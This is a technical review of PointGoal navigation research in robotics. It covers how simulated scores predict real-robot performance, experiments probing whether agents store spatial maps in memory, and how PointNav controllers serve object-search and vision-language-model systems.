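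The laboratory also found that its agent had learned to ignore the colour camera and rely on distance measurements, which look almost the same in simulation and reality. When the developers used extra training signals to make an agent use the camera, it still did extremely well in simulation, but its performance on the robot fell to zero. This failure did not show up in the simulated scores because the simulated images contained nothing unfamiliar to the agent.

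Agents can still learn to use a camera in simulation. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) built a navigation agent around an image network already trained on a wide range of pictures. On a wheeled robot, the version trained to navigate in simulation had a success rate 31 points higher than the version trained on real-world data.

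Their result concerns training, and a simulator can be good for training without being good for testing. *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (Höfer, Bekris and colleagues, 2020) reports a proposal to distinguish a simulator's use as a teacher from its use as a predictor. For example, the simplified simulator for Spot produced agents that never failed on the robot, yet the noise-trained ones had looked worse than the others in simulation.

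### Predicting a score or picking the better agent

The gap between simulated and real success rates varies too much to apply a standard discount to simulated scores. Bono's best agent did 60 points worse on the robot than in simulation, while one of the agents for Spot did 47 points better. A simulated success rate therefore doesn't justify a claim about how often a robot will arrive, unless someone has measured the gap for similar agents on that robot. It is easy to get a rough estimate by testing the robot directly. If the true success rate is near 90%, about 35 runs give a margin of error of roughly 10 points. At six minutes per run, as in Kadian's experiment, this takes three and a half hours. The runs should cover many different routes.

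Finding out which of two agents is better takes much longer. An evaluator needs about 200 runs per agent, or 40 hours for the pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. Simulation could save the most work here, provided it ranks the agents correctly.

SRCC is a Pearson correlation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which deals with models that control robots from images and instructions, points out that this kind of correlation becomes unstable when the agents' real scores are close together and doesn't measure ranking directly. Recent work on robot arms often adds the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that MMRV takes, for each agent, the largest difference in real scores between it and any agent that simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages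 these differences over all agents. An agent with no such ranking errors counts as 0. MMRV therefore penalizes a ranking error more when the two agents' real scores are further apart.

For the SPL scores of Kadian's nine agents, the MMRV is about 0.11 with sliding on and 0.04 with sliding off. With sliding on, one agent led another by 0.32 in simulation but did worse on the robot. With sliding off, every pair that the simulator ranked in the wrong order was within 0.06 in simulation, so all larger leads held on the robot. The 0.06 threshold comes from a single room and isn't a general rule, but it shows why a small lead is weak evidence even in a well-tuned simulator.

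*DREAM* (2026) tested three agents for a robot arm on two tasks, both in reality and in a simulated reconstruction of the scene. The simulation ranked the agents correctly on both tasks (an MMRV of 0), but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower than the real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) used much more data, 752 real trials, and found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real scores for picking up objects.

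Navigation studies have far fewer robot runs. *EgoNav* (2026) tested two systems on a humanoid robot that had to reach a place shown in a photograph. The better one succeeded in 76.7% of simulated episodes and 70% of real ones, and the other in 56.7% and 50%. Both rates fell by 6.7 points on the real robot, so the ranking stayed the same. But each system had only ten robot episodes, and the better one succeeded in two more than the other.

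A simulated PointNav comparison is most trustworthy when the test uses a scan of the building where the robot will work, the simulated robot moves and collides like the real one, and the agents' scores differ clearly and are well below 100%. A comparison between 99.1% and 99.9% in Gibson buildings under v1 rules meets none of these conditions, so it gives little reason to prefer either agent for a real robot.

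## What a high score says about understanding

Researchers sometimes describe successful PointNav agents as understanding something. Anderson and colleagues regarded a correct stop as a sign that the agent understood it had arrived, and the DD-PPO team suspected that its agent had learned how homes are usually laid out. These are different claims, and the task requires some kinds of understanding much more than others:

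| Kind of understanding | Does PointNav require it? |
|---|---|
| Knowing that it has arrived | Yes, but with GPS+Compass the agent only has to react to a small distance reading |
| Representing the building's layout | Not to reach the goal, though it helps to find a short route |
| Recognising objects and rooms | No |
| Planning several moves ahead | Not to reach the goal, though it helps to find a short route |

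Finding a route and stopping are evidently separate skills. The blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues studied in 2023 found their way through unfamiliar houses but needed an extra input to stop reliably.

Those agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes without seeing anything, so a high success rate can't show that an agent recognises objects or rooms. Recognition might still shorten a route. *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (2021) notes that symbolic planners already solve the task robustly enough but have trouble with complex visual reasoning, which suggests that PointNav needs little such reasoning.

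Success also doesn't show that an agent has stored a layout or planned a route. The Bug algorithm does neither, and it reaches every goal if it is given the right direction to turn at each wall.

A score supports a claim about understanding only if agents without that understanding would be unlikely to reach it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent stores a map. If 90% of agents with a map and 60% of agents without one would reach the agent's score, the score raises that probability only to 60%. Better evidence comes from examining the agent's memory, or changing it and watching what the agent does.

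### How far back a blind agent's memory goes

Blind agents are useful for this because they can't navigate by landmarks. Anything their memory holds about a building must come from their own movements during the episode. Wijmans and colleagues first limited how far back that memory reached by rebuilding it at every step from only the last $k$ observations, as if the episode had started $k$ steps earlier.

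With a memory of only one step ($k=1$), success fell to nearly 0%. Performance rose with longer memories and levelled off only at about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 m on average.

The figure for $k=1$ probably exaggerates the need for memory. The goal follower, which has no memory, succeeds in 12% of the same episodes, although it has the advantage of stopping automatically. A trained network that suddenly loses its memory may fail simply because it never met that situation in training. The agent also needs some short-term memory to notice a collision, because it has to compare its position with the previous one.

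The gains from much longer memories are more informative. The researchers also trained new agents with a fixed memory length, so these agents were used to the limit. They did better at any given length than the agent whose memory had been cut, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers could feasibly train, they did not match the agent with unlimited memory. So the agent uses information from hundreds of steps earlier, though the figure of 1,000 steps is less certain.

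The memory also contains a record of collisions. The agent has no bump sensor, but a simple classifier that used a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers gave 96%. Detecting collisions is useful for an agent that follows walls, but it requires only the last two positions and the last action, so it doesn't show that the agent stores a layout.

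### Transplanting a memory

To test for a layout, Wijmans and colleagues adapted an experiment that Emil Menzel published in 1973. A person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps. The version for agents works like this:

1. A blind agent, the donor, walks from a start to a goal in a building that is new to it.
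2. The researchers copy its final memory into a second blind agent, the recipient, which has the same design but its own training.
3. The recipient makes the same journey, or the journey back from the goal to the start.

The donor earns nothing when the recipient does well, so its training gave it no reason to store information for another agent. The building is new to the recipient too. These are the SPL scores on a scale of 100, with the control scores calculated from the reported difference of 13 points:

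| Agent | SPL |
|---|---|
| Donor | 62.9 |
| Recipient with the donor's memory | 85.0 |
| Recipient with an empty memory | about 72 |
| Recipient with a memory from an untrained network | about 72 |

For the last row, the researchers led a network with random weights along the donor's path and transplanted the resulting memory, which was no better than an empty one. A network therefore has to learn to record a journey in a useful form.

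The donor's memory raised SPL by 13 points. The gap between donor and recipient is larger, at 22 points, partly because the researchers dropped the 5% of episodes that the donor failed. Dropping those episodes would raise the donor's own SPL to about 66. The remaining 6 points or so may come from differences in training, since even recipients with empty memories did better than the donor. The transplant also raised the success rate by 4 points over both controls.

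The recipient did equally well in both directions, within the margin of error. A stored list of the donor's turns would help little on the way back, so the memory must represent the route more flexibly.

Most of the saving comes from leaving out detours. The researchers marked detours by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of them. A typical detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m, and recipients with the donor's memory skipped much more of this distance than the controls did. They also crossed floor that the donor had never touched, but stayed close to its path. In episodes where the donor's path was less efficient than average, the recipient was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of that path, and 0.55 m on the way back. These distances are one or two forward steps, so the recipients seem to have been cutting corners rather than discovering new rooms.

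Detours disappear because the donor's memory holds less accurate information about them than about the useful part of the route, and the recipient is given that memory. The researchers found this by training another network to work out from the memory where the agent had been earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the network was off by 1.0 m on average, compared with 3.2 m when it received a memory from a different episode. Its error was larger for positions on a detour.

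In another test, the recipient got no position readings and had to rely on the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. It often completed routes of up to 5 m.

### Drawing a floor plan from memory

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network, called a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the donor's final memory. It marked each cell of a grid as free or blocked, but only within 2.5 m of places the agent had visited. To score a drawing, they divided the area that the drawn and true maps share by the total area that either covers:

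$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This measure is called intersection over union. It averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network. If the drawing and the true map each show 100 m² of free floor, about 49 m² overlap at 32.5% and about 22 m² at 12.5%. The drawing is rough, but the trained agent's memory clearly contributes to it.

The decoder also contributes. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The blind agent had never touched this second wall, so it couldn't have detected it. The decoder had learned from other buildings that corridors have two sides. The researchers acknowledge that the memory alone isn't sufficient for such predictions.

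For this reason, the transplant is better evidence than the floor plan. A decoder can extract information that no agent would ever use. In the transplant, an agent of the same design used the donor's memory to take shorter routes, which shows that the information is in a form an agent can act on. But the recipient had to learn to read such memories during its own training, so the experiment doesn't prove that the donor used its memory in the same way.

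Whether this memory counts as a map depends partly on the definition. Wijmans and colleagues use the word for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's stricter 1978 definition of a cognitive map requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting point without being told its own position. The blind agents always received their exact position, and the researchers do not claim that the agents meet this definition.

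### Agents with a camera

One might expect an agent with a depth camera to store a better map, because it detects walls from a distance. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on a DD-PPO agent with a depth camera and an SPL of 0.956 on the Gibson validation episodes. The result was mixed:

| Measure | Trained agent | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
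| Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the decoder's accuracy on free cells and its accuracy on blocked cells. Guessing gives 50%.

The untrained network scored above both the 40.1% and the blind agent's 32.5%, possibly because the decoder marked nearly every cell as free. If 43% of the cells are free, a drawing with no walls scores 43% on intersection over union and 50% on balanced accuracy, close to the untrained network's results. The trained agent's 61.8% suggests that its memory holds some information about walls, but this is weak evidence of a map.

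The transplant was not feasible for these agents because their paths are already almost as short as possible, so a transplanted memory could hardly improve them. The evidence of a map is therefore weaker for the depth agent, even though it scores much higher. The researchers suspect that the depth agent had an easier solution, whereas blindness made the problem hard enough that a map was worth learning. They add that an agent with a camera might store something sparser, such as which places are connected, and get the details from the camera.

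Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated rooms in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022). They trained agents for PointNav and for finding named objects, then led each one along the same routes, which a person had recorded with deliberate collisions and repeat visits. They tried to predict facts such as the distance to the goal and whether a nearby spot was reachable from the 512 units of each agent's memory.

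The PointNav agents' memories predicted reachable spots well, but memories from untrained networks predicted them too, so good predictions alone don't show that the agents had learned about obstacles. Some of this information is almost directly available in the inputs. For example, if the distance to the goal has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the spot behind it is reachable. Even with the position readings replaced by noise, one of the two trained agents did no better than its untrained counterpart at predicting reachable spots from images.

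Dwivedi and colleagues then switched off individual units by fixing them at their average value. Removing 50 units that predicted reachable spots, or 50 random units, had almost no effect on the PointNav agent. Removing 6 units that carried the distance to the goal caused a drastic drop in performance. The agent clearly depends on its goal reading. It is less clear whether it uses stored information about obstacles, because other units may hold copies of what the researchers removed.

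By contrast, reachable spots in front of the object-seeking agent and places it had already visited could be predicted from its memory. Predictions from untrained networks were much worse. Removing the units that encoded reachable spots lengthened the agent's paths. Yet this agent succeeded in only 46% of episodes, compared with 93% and 88% for the two PointNav agents. Remembering where it has looked helps an agent that has to search, but may be unnecessary for one that has exact coordinates.

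### Evidence from a robot

Janny and colleagues found clearer signs of spatial memory in an agent with sensors that view its surroundings. They analysed 262 episodes on a real robot and could decode a map of the 3 by 3 m area around the agent from its memory. When they erased the memory every three seconds, success fell from 100% to 75%.

Both sides of the debate can cite this result. Most episodes did not require information older than three seconds, as one would expect if the robot mainly reacts to what it senses. However, a quarter of the episodes failed without it. Some of those failures may have come from the disruption itself, as with the blind agent whose memory reached back only one step. A 3 by 3 m map covers about the area of a small room, so it could help the robot get round a table that has just left its field of view, but it can't show which of two corridors leads to the goal.

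The same experiments provide the most direct evidence about planning. The agent's memory contained short-term plans, but Janny and colleagues describe "tunnel vision" and found no evidence of correct long-term plans. Similarly, a decoder could predict from the blind agents' memory where they would be 10 steps later, but its predictions over longer periods were no better than chance. Its errors were especially large when an agent was about to turn back, which makes sense because an agent that expected a dead end would not have walked into it.

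### What DD-PPO's mistakes suggest

DD-PPO's ability to backtrack from wrong turns shows that it does more than walk towards the goal, since a program that did only that would keep returning to the same wall. Wijmans and colleagues found that the agent still reached the goal in 99.0% of the longer episodes in which its path was imperfect.

An agent can backtrack without a map, though. It could learn to turn around at a dead end and then prefer passages it has not just come from, which takes only a little memory. To show more than this, the agent would have to avoid a passage it had explored much earlier and could no longer see.

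The agent gets stuck near the hole in the building with the missing wall, which points to a limit that the average score doesn't show. GPS+Compass still gives the agent's exact position there, so an agent with a usable record of its route should be able to leave the way it came, if that way is still open. Its failure to leave suggests that a strange depth image can override whatever is in memory. Wijmans and colleagues propose an image encoder that handles missing values explicitly, which treats the problem as one of perception.

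The agent's failures on short flights of stairs are poor evidence that it lacks a map, because its position sensor doesn't report height and the episodes rarely required using stairs.

### Maps or reactive shortcuts?

*Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) cites Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats reasoned about shortcuts. A purely reactive agent can't do this because it chooses each move from what it senses now, or sensed a moment ago, without a stored layout. The transplant is evidence for emergent maps because it met Tolman's criterion in a network that nobody had designed to store maps and that had no map-related training.

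The memory may hold one good route and little else. In every transplant, the recipient travelled between the donor's own start and goal, so a route with the detours removed would produce the same improvement. So would a record of which way to turn at each wall, which is all the Bug algorithm needs. The floor plans and the short cuts across unvisited floor suggest that the memory holds somewhat more, but both effects are modest.

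The case that agents rely on reactive shortcuts rests on agents with cameras. *Learning with a Mole* (2023) explains why training would favour these shortcuts. The camera shows the nearest obstacles at every step, so an agent can earn reward early on by learning to avoid them without any memory. A map helps only on the less frequent occasions when the agent needs something it saw earlier. If the agent also has an exact arrow to the goal, heading for the open space nearest to that direction will work in many homes. This fits the mixed floor-plan result, the units that Dwivedi's group could remove without harm, and the 75% of robot episodes that still succeeded under regular erasure.

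A failure to decode a map doesn't show that none exists. The decoder was built to recover a detailed grid, while the agent may store a sparse network of places. Erasing the robot's memory did cause it to fail a quarter of its episodes. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, add evidence from simpler agents that learned to solve flat mazes. Disturbing the parts of the network most closely related to the agent's behaviour sharply worsened its navigation, which shows that those parts matter in a way that decoding alone can't. But the goal units in Dwivedi's experiment mattered just as much, and they held a distance reading, so the result doesn't show whether the maze agents relied on a layout.

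An agent's ordinary memory can hold more spatial information than the agent learns to store from reward alone. In *Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021), an agent without a built-in map had to find several objects in one episode. Adding training signals about object locations raised its success rate from 16.7% to 43.0%. That task rewards an agent for remembering objects it passed earlier. PointNav rarely does, because each episode has a single goal and the memory is reset afterward.

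There is good evidence that blind agents have a usable spatial memory, but for agents with cameras the evidence is good only over short distances and times. A near-perfect score doesn't help us tell whether an agent with a camera has such a memory, because the easiest way to earn that score may be to use the camera well.

### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive test would need the agent to make a choice that depends on something it saw much earlier. Suppose an agent with a depth camera walks down a corridor and looks into two rooms, A and B, of which only A has a second exit. The agent then turns a corner and can no longer see either door. The experimenter now gives it a new goal that it can reach only through room A. The goal lies midway between the two rooms, so its direction doesn't indicate which one to enter.

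The experimenter runs the trial with the agent's own memory, with a memory that covers only the last three seconds, and with a memory from a copy of the building in which the exits are exchanged. If the agent relies on a stored layout, its first choice should follow the memory:

| Memory | Agent with a map | Reactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | mostly room A | about half and half |
| Last three seconds only | about half and half | about half and half |
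| From the copy with exchanged exits | mostly room B | about half and half |

The test with exchanged memory matters most, because an agent that confidently walks to the wrong room must be using what the memory contains. An agent that does worse after losing its memory may simply be confused. With 200 independent trials, the margin of error around an even split is about 7 percentage points, so a moderate preference would be detectable. The trials should cover many buildings, and some should have a new goal with an obvious route, to check that the agent can cope with a change of goal at all.

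A memory transplant could also work for camera agents if the recipient were blind. A blind recipient would have plenty of room to improve, which removes the obstacle that stopped Wijmans's group. *Learning with a Mole* uses a similar arrangement for training. A blind helper has to navigate with a seeing agent's memory, and training changes that memory until the helper can. A test would have to keep the seeing agent's network fixed, because further training would create the map the test was meant to find. It should also send the recipient to places other than the original goal. If the recipient took shorter paths to those places than it did with an empty memory, the transplanted memory would have to contain more than a single good route.

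## Whether the skill carries over to other tasks

Few people need a robot that can only go to given coordinates, so much of the interest in PointNav comes from the hope that a trained agent can be used for other tasks. A developer can train the agent further on a new task, or leave it unchanged and have another program supply its target coordinates.

### Fleeing and exploring

Wijmans and colleagues tried both approaches in 2019. They took a DD-PPO agent with a colour camera, removed its GPS+Compass and gave it two tasks that have no goal coordinate. In Flee, the agent has to get as far as possible from its starting point. In Exploration, it has to visit as many different one-metre cubes of space as it can. The rewards for each step are

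$$r_{\text{flee}} = 5\,(D_t - D_{t-1}), \qquad r_{\text{explore}} = 0.25\,(V_t - V_{t-1})$$

where $D_t$ is the geodesic distance from the start, divided by the largest distance the agent could reach, and $V_t$ is the number of cubes visited so far. If the farthest reachable point is 20 m away and the agent ends 15 m from the start, it collects 3.75 in Flee. An agent that visits 40 new cubes collects 10 in Exploration.

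The researchers compared five ways of building an agent for these tasks:

| Variant | Image encoder | Part that chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | new | new |
| ImageNet encoder | trained on ImageNet photographs, then fixed | new |
| PointNav encoder | from the PointNav agent, fixed | new |
| Fine-tuned | from the PointNav agent, fixed | from the PointNav agent, trained further |
| Controller | from the PointNav agent, fixed | from the PointNav agent, fixed, with a new planner that sends it goals |

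ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs often used to train image encoders. The fine-tuned agent still required a goal as input, so the researchers gave it an arbitrary one, which it quickly learned to ignore. In the last variant, the planner outputs a new goal coordinate at every step, and the unchanged PointNav agent moves toward it.

Nearly all the variants that reused earlier training did better than the agent trained from scratch. The PointNav encoder did far better than the ImageNet encoder, and the fine-tuned agent learned both tasks quickly. The controller did better on Flee than the variant with a PointNav encoder and a new policy, and about as well on Exploration.

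Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned general skills in navigating and understanding scenes. The evidence for movement skills is good, because the fine-tuned agent had the same encoder as the third variant and differed only in its policy's initial weights. The evidence about vision is harder to interpret. The PointNav encoder had trained on images from the same simulator, while the ImageNet encoder had trained on ordinary photographs, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with Habitat's images. Both tasks also reward an agent for finding free space and moving through it, much as PointNav does, and neither requires it to distinguish objects such as chairs and tables.

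### Finding objects

Object search does require this. In AI Habitat's 2020 contest, agents had to find an object from one of 21 categories, such as a chair, in an unseen Matterport3D building. They had noise-free cameras and an exact GPS+Compass. To succeed, they had to stop within 1 m of any object in that category, at a spot from which they could see it by turning or by looking up or down.

The best entry succeeded in 25% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.10. By then, DD-PPO was reaching nearly every PointNav goal with the same position sensor. The entry came from Chaplot's team, which had won both PointNav tracks the year before, so poor movement probably doesn't explain the low success rate.

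The winner of the 2020 PointNav track succeeded in 28% of episodes, about as rarely as the object-search winner, but it had no position sensor. It ended 2.29 m from its goal on average, compared with 6.33 m for the object-search winner. Matterport3D's larger buildings may explain part of the difference, but the distances suggest that the PointNav agent often got near its goal and stopped in the wrong place, while the object-search agent often never got near the right object.

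Besides recognising its goal and knowing where such things tend to be, an object-seeking agent must judge when to give up on a room. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a mug is in the kitchen. The agent has checked 80% of the places in the kitchen where the mug could be and hasn't found it. The chance that it is in the kitchen has dropped to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4} = 23\%$$

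so the agent should probably try another room, unless checking the last few places takes very little time. A PointNav agent also has to abandon dead ends, but its distance reading at least tells it whether it has arrived.

Because of this difference, developers can train a PointNav agent to imitate shortest paths, but those paths would mislead an agent learning to search for an object, because they lead straight to a location the agent could not have known. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* describes training paths that instead follow the middle of corridors and rooms, take a random branch at each junction and turn back at dead ends.

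The Qwen team says this encourages a thorough room-by-room search, which finds more objects but makes paths longer. On a test with unfamiliar object types, the team's smaller model succeeds in 53.1% of episodes with an SPL of 0.21. ABot-N0, which has cameras facing in all directions, succeeds about as often (54.0%) but has a higher SPL of 0.31.

### Language models that choose where to go

Many recent systems rely on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers in text, for recognition and search strategy. The model picks a place to go, and a trained PointNav policy drives there. *ImagineNav++* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to search for an object in unfamiliar homes. The agent looks in six directions, and a small network trained on recordings of people predicts where a person would go next in each. An image generator then produces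 the view from each place. The vision-language model chooses the most promising view, and the PointNav policy drives to the corresponding point, usually about 2 m away. The agent repeats this until it finds the object.

With this arrangement, the language model doesn't have to do geometry. Wang and colleagues argue that such models are better at choosing between pictures than at working out three-dimensional coordinates. The language model also runs only once per waypoint, while the much smaller PointNav network chooses every step and turn.

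A system by Zhou, Yap and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Over Maps*, does the search before the robot moves. Someone first records the building with a colour and depth camera, and the system stores a selection of the images along with the camera's position for each. When a user asks for an object, it works like this:

1. An image-and-text matching program picks the 10 stored images that best fit the request.
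2. A vision-language model answers whether the object is visible in each image and rates its visibility from 0 to 10. The system normally discards the images without the object and ranks the rest.
3. Another program outlines the object in the remaining images. The depth readings turn the outlined pixels into points in the building's coordinates, and the system groups the points into separate objects if there are several candidates.
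4. A DD-PPO policy receives the distance and bearing of the nearest candidate and starts driving.
5. At every step, the system checks which of the object's points the camera should be able to see and makes the closest visible one the new goal. It clears the policy's memory whenever the goal changes.
6. If the policy outputs a stop, the system first compares the object's points with the current depth image. If it can confirm fewer than 5% of the points in the field of view as visible, it replaces the stop with a step forward.
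7. If the robot gets stuck, the system sends it to the next candidate.

The sixth step is necessary because the policy receives only the distance and bearing of its goal. If a lamp is 30 cm away on the other side of a wall, the policy gets the same reading as it would without the wall. If 1,000 of the lamp's points should be in view but the depth image confirms only 30 (3%), the system overrides the stop. But a step forward won't get the robot through the wall, so it may still have to find a way around or try another candidate.

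The policy also faces goals unlike any in its PointNav training. In Habitat's PointNav episodes, the goal is always on walkable floor with a path leading to it, but here it is on the surface of an object, where the robot cannot stand. The system also clears the policy's memory so often that it makes little use of any long-term map the policy might have learned to store.

These are the object-search results in HM3D buildings:

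| System | Building recorded beforehand | Success | SPL | SPL divided by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | no | 58.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, smaller model | no | 75.6% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Zhou and colleagues | yes | 76.7% | 0.51 | 0.66 |

The tests differ in their episodes and success rules, so small differences in score mean little. The last system also has what Anderson and colleagues called a recorded tour, so its score doesn't measure how well it would search an unknown building. Its advantage over the Qwen model is almost entirely in path length. Even with the recording, its successful paths are far less efficient than those of DD-PPO in PointNav, where the same ratio is about 0.97. One likely reason is that the system first tries the candidate nearest in a straight line, which may not be the nearest by a walkable path or even the right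 object.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their system on a Spot robot, which reached the requested object in 22 of 25 trials. The 95% interval for its success rate is 69% to 97%. Without the vision-language model, the robot succeeded in 19 trials, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What a PointGoal score predicts about the whole system

If an agent has to reach ten waypoints in a row and any failure ends the search, a controller that reaches 97% of its goals will complete 74% of the searches, while one that reaches 99.8% will complete 98%. By this reasoning, small differences between PointNav scores would matter a lot.

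Missing a waypoint rarely ends the task, because the language model can choose another. The waypoints are also much closer than most PointNav goals, so the controller's success rate on short routes matters more than its average over all routes. But the language model may place a waypoint inside a sofa, which never happens in a PointNav test, so an ordinary PointNav score doesn't show how the controller behaves in that case.

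The experiments by Wang and colleagues show how much the result can vary with the same controller. They changed only the vision-language model and gave the agent real images of the candidate places instead of generated ones:

| Vision-language model | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 48% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 66% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71% | 0.41 |

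Each of these figures appears to come from about 100 episodes, so the order of the last four could be due to chance, but the gap between them and LLaVA is too large to be. With GPT-4o-mini, removing the views of candidate places and the memory of earlier images also lowered success from 70% to 43%. A reader could not have predicted from the controller's PointNav score alone whether the whole system would succeed in 43% or 71% of its searches.

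Wang and colleagues also identified three causes of failed searches. The image generator sometimes added objects that were not there, which misled the language model. The simulator's labels missed some objects, so it counted correct finds as failures. Sometimes the target was hard to recognise, and the agent did not stop at the right time. None of these is a driving error, but the researchers give examples and no counts, so the controller may still have caused some of the failures.

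Liu and colleagues' STOPWATCH experiments give a better idea of how much each source of failure contributes. Correct information about objects and distances raised success from 52% to 89%, and all other problems, including movement, accounted for the remaining 11%.

The results of Zhou and colleagues point the same way. In a separate test, their system looked for named types of object in the recorded images, and at least one of its five best guesses was within 1.5 m of a correct object in 79.5% of cases. Even a robot that drove perfectly would have failed in most of the other 20.5%. The navigation tests used different episodes, so the two rates can't be subtracted, but failure to locate the object could explain most of the failed searches.

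These systems therefore need a controller that succeeds at PointNav, but once the controller is good, its success rate predicts little about which system will find more objects. An evaluator can measure how many failures the controller causes by running every search twice, once with the real controller and once with a program that follows the shortest path to each waypoint. The increase in success is how much a better controller could add. It also helps to record how many of the chosen waypoints are reachable and how many the controller reaches.

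### PointGoal training in general models

General navigation models can work without a separate controller. The Qwen model uses one network for PointNav, instruction following, object search, tracking and driving, and for each task the network outputs a short path of eight waypoints. A larger language model can plan and switch the network between modes during a task. For example, it may use object-search mode until a likely candidate comes into view, then PointNav mode to approach it.

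According to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*, PointNav data isolate route planning, obstacle avoidance and a smooth approach to the goal, without the detailed instructions of other tasks. They make up about 6% of the 15.6 million training samples. In the last 1.5 m before the goal, the example paths take smaller and smaller steps to teach the model to stop smoothly. However, 62,000 of the 984,000 PointNav samples do use language, replacing the coordinate with a short command such as "Turn left 90 degrees".

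The larger version of the model succeeds in 72.1% and 76.5% of episodes on two standard tests of following instructions in unseen buildings. Combined with a planner, it correctly answers 76.7% of questions on a test where the agent must explore a home to find the answer, compared with 69.2% for the best earlier system.

The team recommends PointNav as a controlled baseline, but its summary of benchmark results covers five other kinds of task and leaves PointNav out. Without a PointNav score, a reader can't tell whether an agent that failed an instruction-following episode more likely misunderstood the instruction or moved poorly.

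The results also don't show how much the PointNav data contributed to the other skills. More navigation data improved most results, but the team increased the data for all the tasks together. To isolate the effect of the PointNav data, the team would have to train the same model with and without it, keeping the total amount of data the same.

### Different goals on the same routes

Changing the task usually changes the buildings and routes too, which makes it hard to say how much the type of goal matters. In *AirPlayground*, Zhang and colleagues kept the scenes, starting positions and destinations of their drone flights fixed and changed only what the drone knew about its goal. It received either the goal's relative coordinates, a series of images taken along a planned route, or no goal at all.

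All seven models succeeded less often without a goal. Three did better with images as goals than with coordinates. So a coordinate is not always the easiest kind of goal, even though it doesn't require the model to recognize anything.

The images showed the drones the way as well as the destination, because they came from points along a route that a planner had already found. In the bedroom example from the start of this report, such a series would show the door and then the corridor, while the coordinate would point at the wall. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the goal's format with the effect of having directions. A fourth setting, with a single image taken at the destination, would separate the two.

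A drone that isn't told where its goal is can also reach it by chance. Zhang and colleagues normally start a drone facing within 45 degrees of its goal, and it succeeds as soon as it comes within 45 cm, without having to stop. In open space, a drone that flew straight ahead would reach a goal 5 m away about 11% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model uses its goal should subtract its success rate when it isn't given one, just as a blind agent's score helps show how much another agent uses its camera.
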